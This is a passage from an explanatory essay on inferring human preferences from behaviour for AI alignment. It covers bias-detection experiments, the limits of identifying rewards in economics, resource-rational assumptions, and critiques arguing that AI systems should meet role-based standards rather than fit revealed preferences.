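An onlooker who can intervene can expose confirmation bias by making an option fail several times in a row. Unbiased users soon give up on it, while strongly biased users explain the failures away and keep choosing it. In the simulations, the onlooker could tell the two kinds of user apart about 95% of the time after 16 rounds if users had to keep trying the failing option, and after 27 rounds if they could leave it.

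This intervention doesn't solve the problem of the men and women in the two towns, because it detects confirmation bias, while the impossibility proof concerns a fixed bias. If a customer sometimes overlooks good coffee but never mistakes bad coffee for good, he reacts to a run of bad coffees just as an unbiased person would, so the test can't detect his bias. Biechy and colleagues leave open what would expose other fixed biases, and whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias.

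The paper also points out that sixteen failures in a row would drive real users away, and that nobody should fabricate results to test people without their consent. The test also used simulated users. A real customer who keeps going back after a bad week might do so out of loyalty or habit, and the test can't detect either unless the model includes them.

### Assumptions from economics and psychology

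Economists have inferred preferences from choices for decades, and have had to state their assumptions to do so. Even a perfectly rational person's choices can fit more than one set of preferences. Suppose a park's only entrance is a gate that leads nowhere else. Someone who goes there daily might value the park or passing through the gate. As Rawat and Rust explain, reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour in another. If the city opened a nearer entrance, only the person who valued the park would use it. Researchers have proved that observing a rational softmax chooser in two sufficiently different environments can determine the chooser's rewards up to a constant.

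Experiments of this kind don't solve the problem Mindermann and Armstrong raised, because their argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer doesn't know the planner, the process that turns the person's values into actions, whereas the proof about two environments assumes the planner is known.

Another common assumption is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. A researcher can then measure those probabilities and attribute everything else about people's choices to preferences. This is risky, given how people treat evidence and base rates. The onlooker in the picnic example made such an assumption and mistook an error of belief for a preference.

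Researchers can also do the reverse and infer what people believe by assuming they know what people want. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so one study used players' choices of where to serve to infer how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. This is convincing in tennis because the rules determine what counts as winning, but most of life has no such rules.

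Economists also often fix the value of one action in advance, since choices reveal only differences in value. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. A perfect fit is always possible, because a researcher can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. For a student who studies most evenings, this gives studying a high reward, as though the student enjoyed it for its own sake and had no exam to pass. Still, some predictions are the same under all the rewards that fit, so a researcher with a limited question may not need to know which are the true ones.

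Psychology could supply more realistic assumptions about the planner. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose starting by assuming that people are resource-rational. Explanations that require implausible amounts of computation would get a low prior, and choices made after long thought would count for more than hasty ones. They suggest this may avoid the problem that simplicity could not. The onlooker would have a principle for predicting which biases to expect, instead of an endless list of them.

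The principle probably helps to distinguish between planners that are all trying to do well, such as a forgetful person and an impatient one. It can't exclude Alice's mirror image, however, because a planner that works to get the least of what it values can need as much computation as one that works to get the most. We can exclude the mirror image by assuming that people try to get what they value, which is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, though hardly anybody would dispute it. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered resource-rationality, but thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that explaining biases as optimal for our ancestors' environment treats evolution's goals as ours.

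The most obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. Strictly, the theorems still apply, because answers are behaviour too, and a complete policy already includes everything a person would say. Somebody who says "I want to quit smoking" could be a perfect maximiser who values saying so. People's accounts of their own values also change with details such as the order of the questions. But if we assume that people usually mean what they say, their answers provide evidence that their other actions can't. The smoker may have refused treatment because he loves smoking or because he fears relapse, and we could learn which from his explanation.

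### Whether preferences are the right thing to look for

Some critics think that even a complete and correct list of someone's preferences would leave out what matters. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences revealed by behaviour mix values with impulse purchases, addiction and social pressure, and give no way to tell the values from the rest. A service that learns from behaviour will treat a user who scrolls for hours as wanting to scroll, even as the user's friendships suffer.

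Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose. They judge the options in several ways, such as how honest, beautiful or healthy they are, and then weigh those judgements against one another. Sometimes this weighing doesn't produce a preference. Someone deciding between a democracy where they risk poverty and a comfortable country without political freedom may prefer neither, without being indifferent between them. A single utility function can't represent this, and an observer who fitted one to the person's eventual choice would infer a preference the person never had.

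They therefore propose that AI systems aim instead to meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Such a system wouldn't need to work out everything a person values. It could also learn what words like "helpful" mean from how people use them in writing, as language models seem to do to some extent, rather than from people's choices alone.

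This would reduce the problem but not remove it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether an action was helpful involves estimating what the other person was trying to do. An assistant that meets Alice on her way to the café still has to decide whether to point out the doughnut shop. The standards of its role might require it to ask her first, but they can't determine which answer it should trust if she says "the café" at home and "doughnuts" at the shop door.
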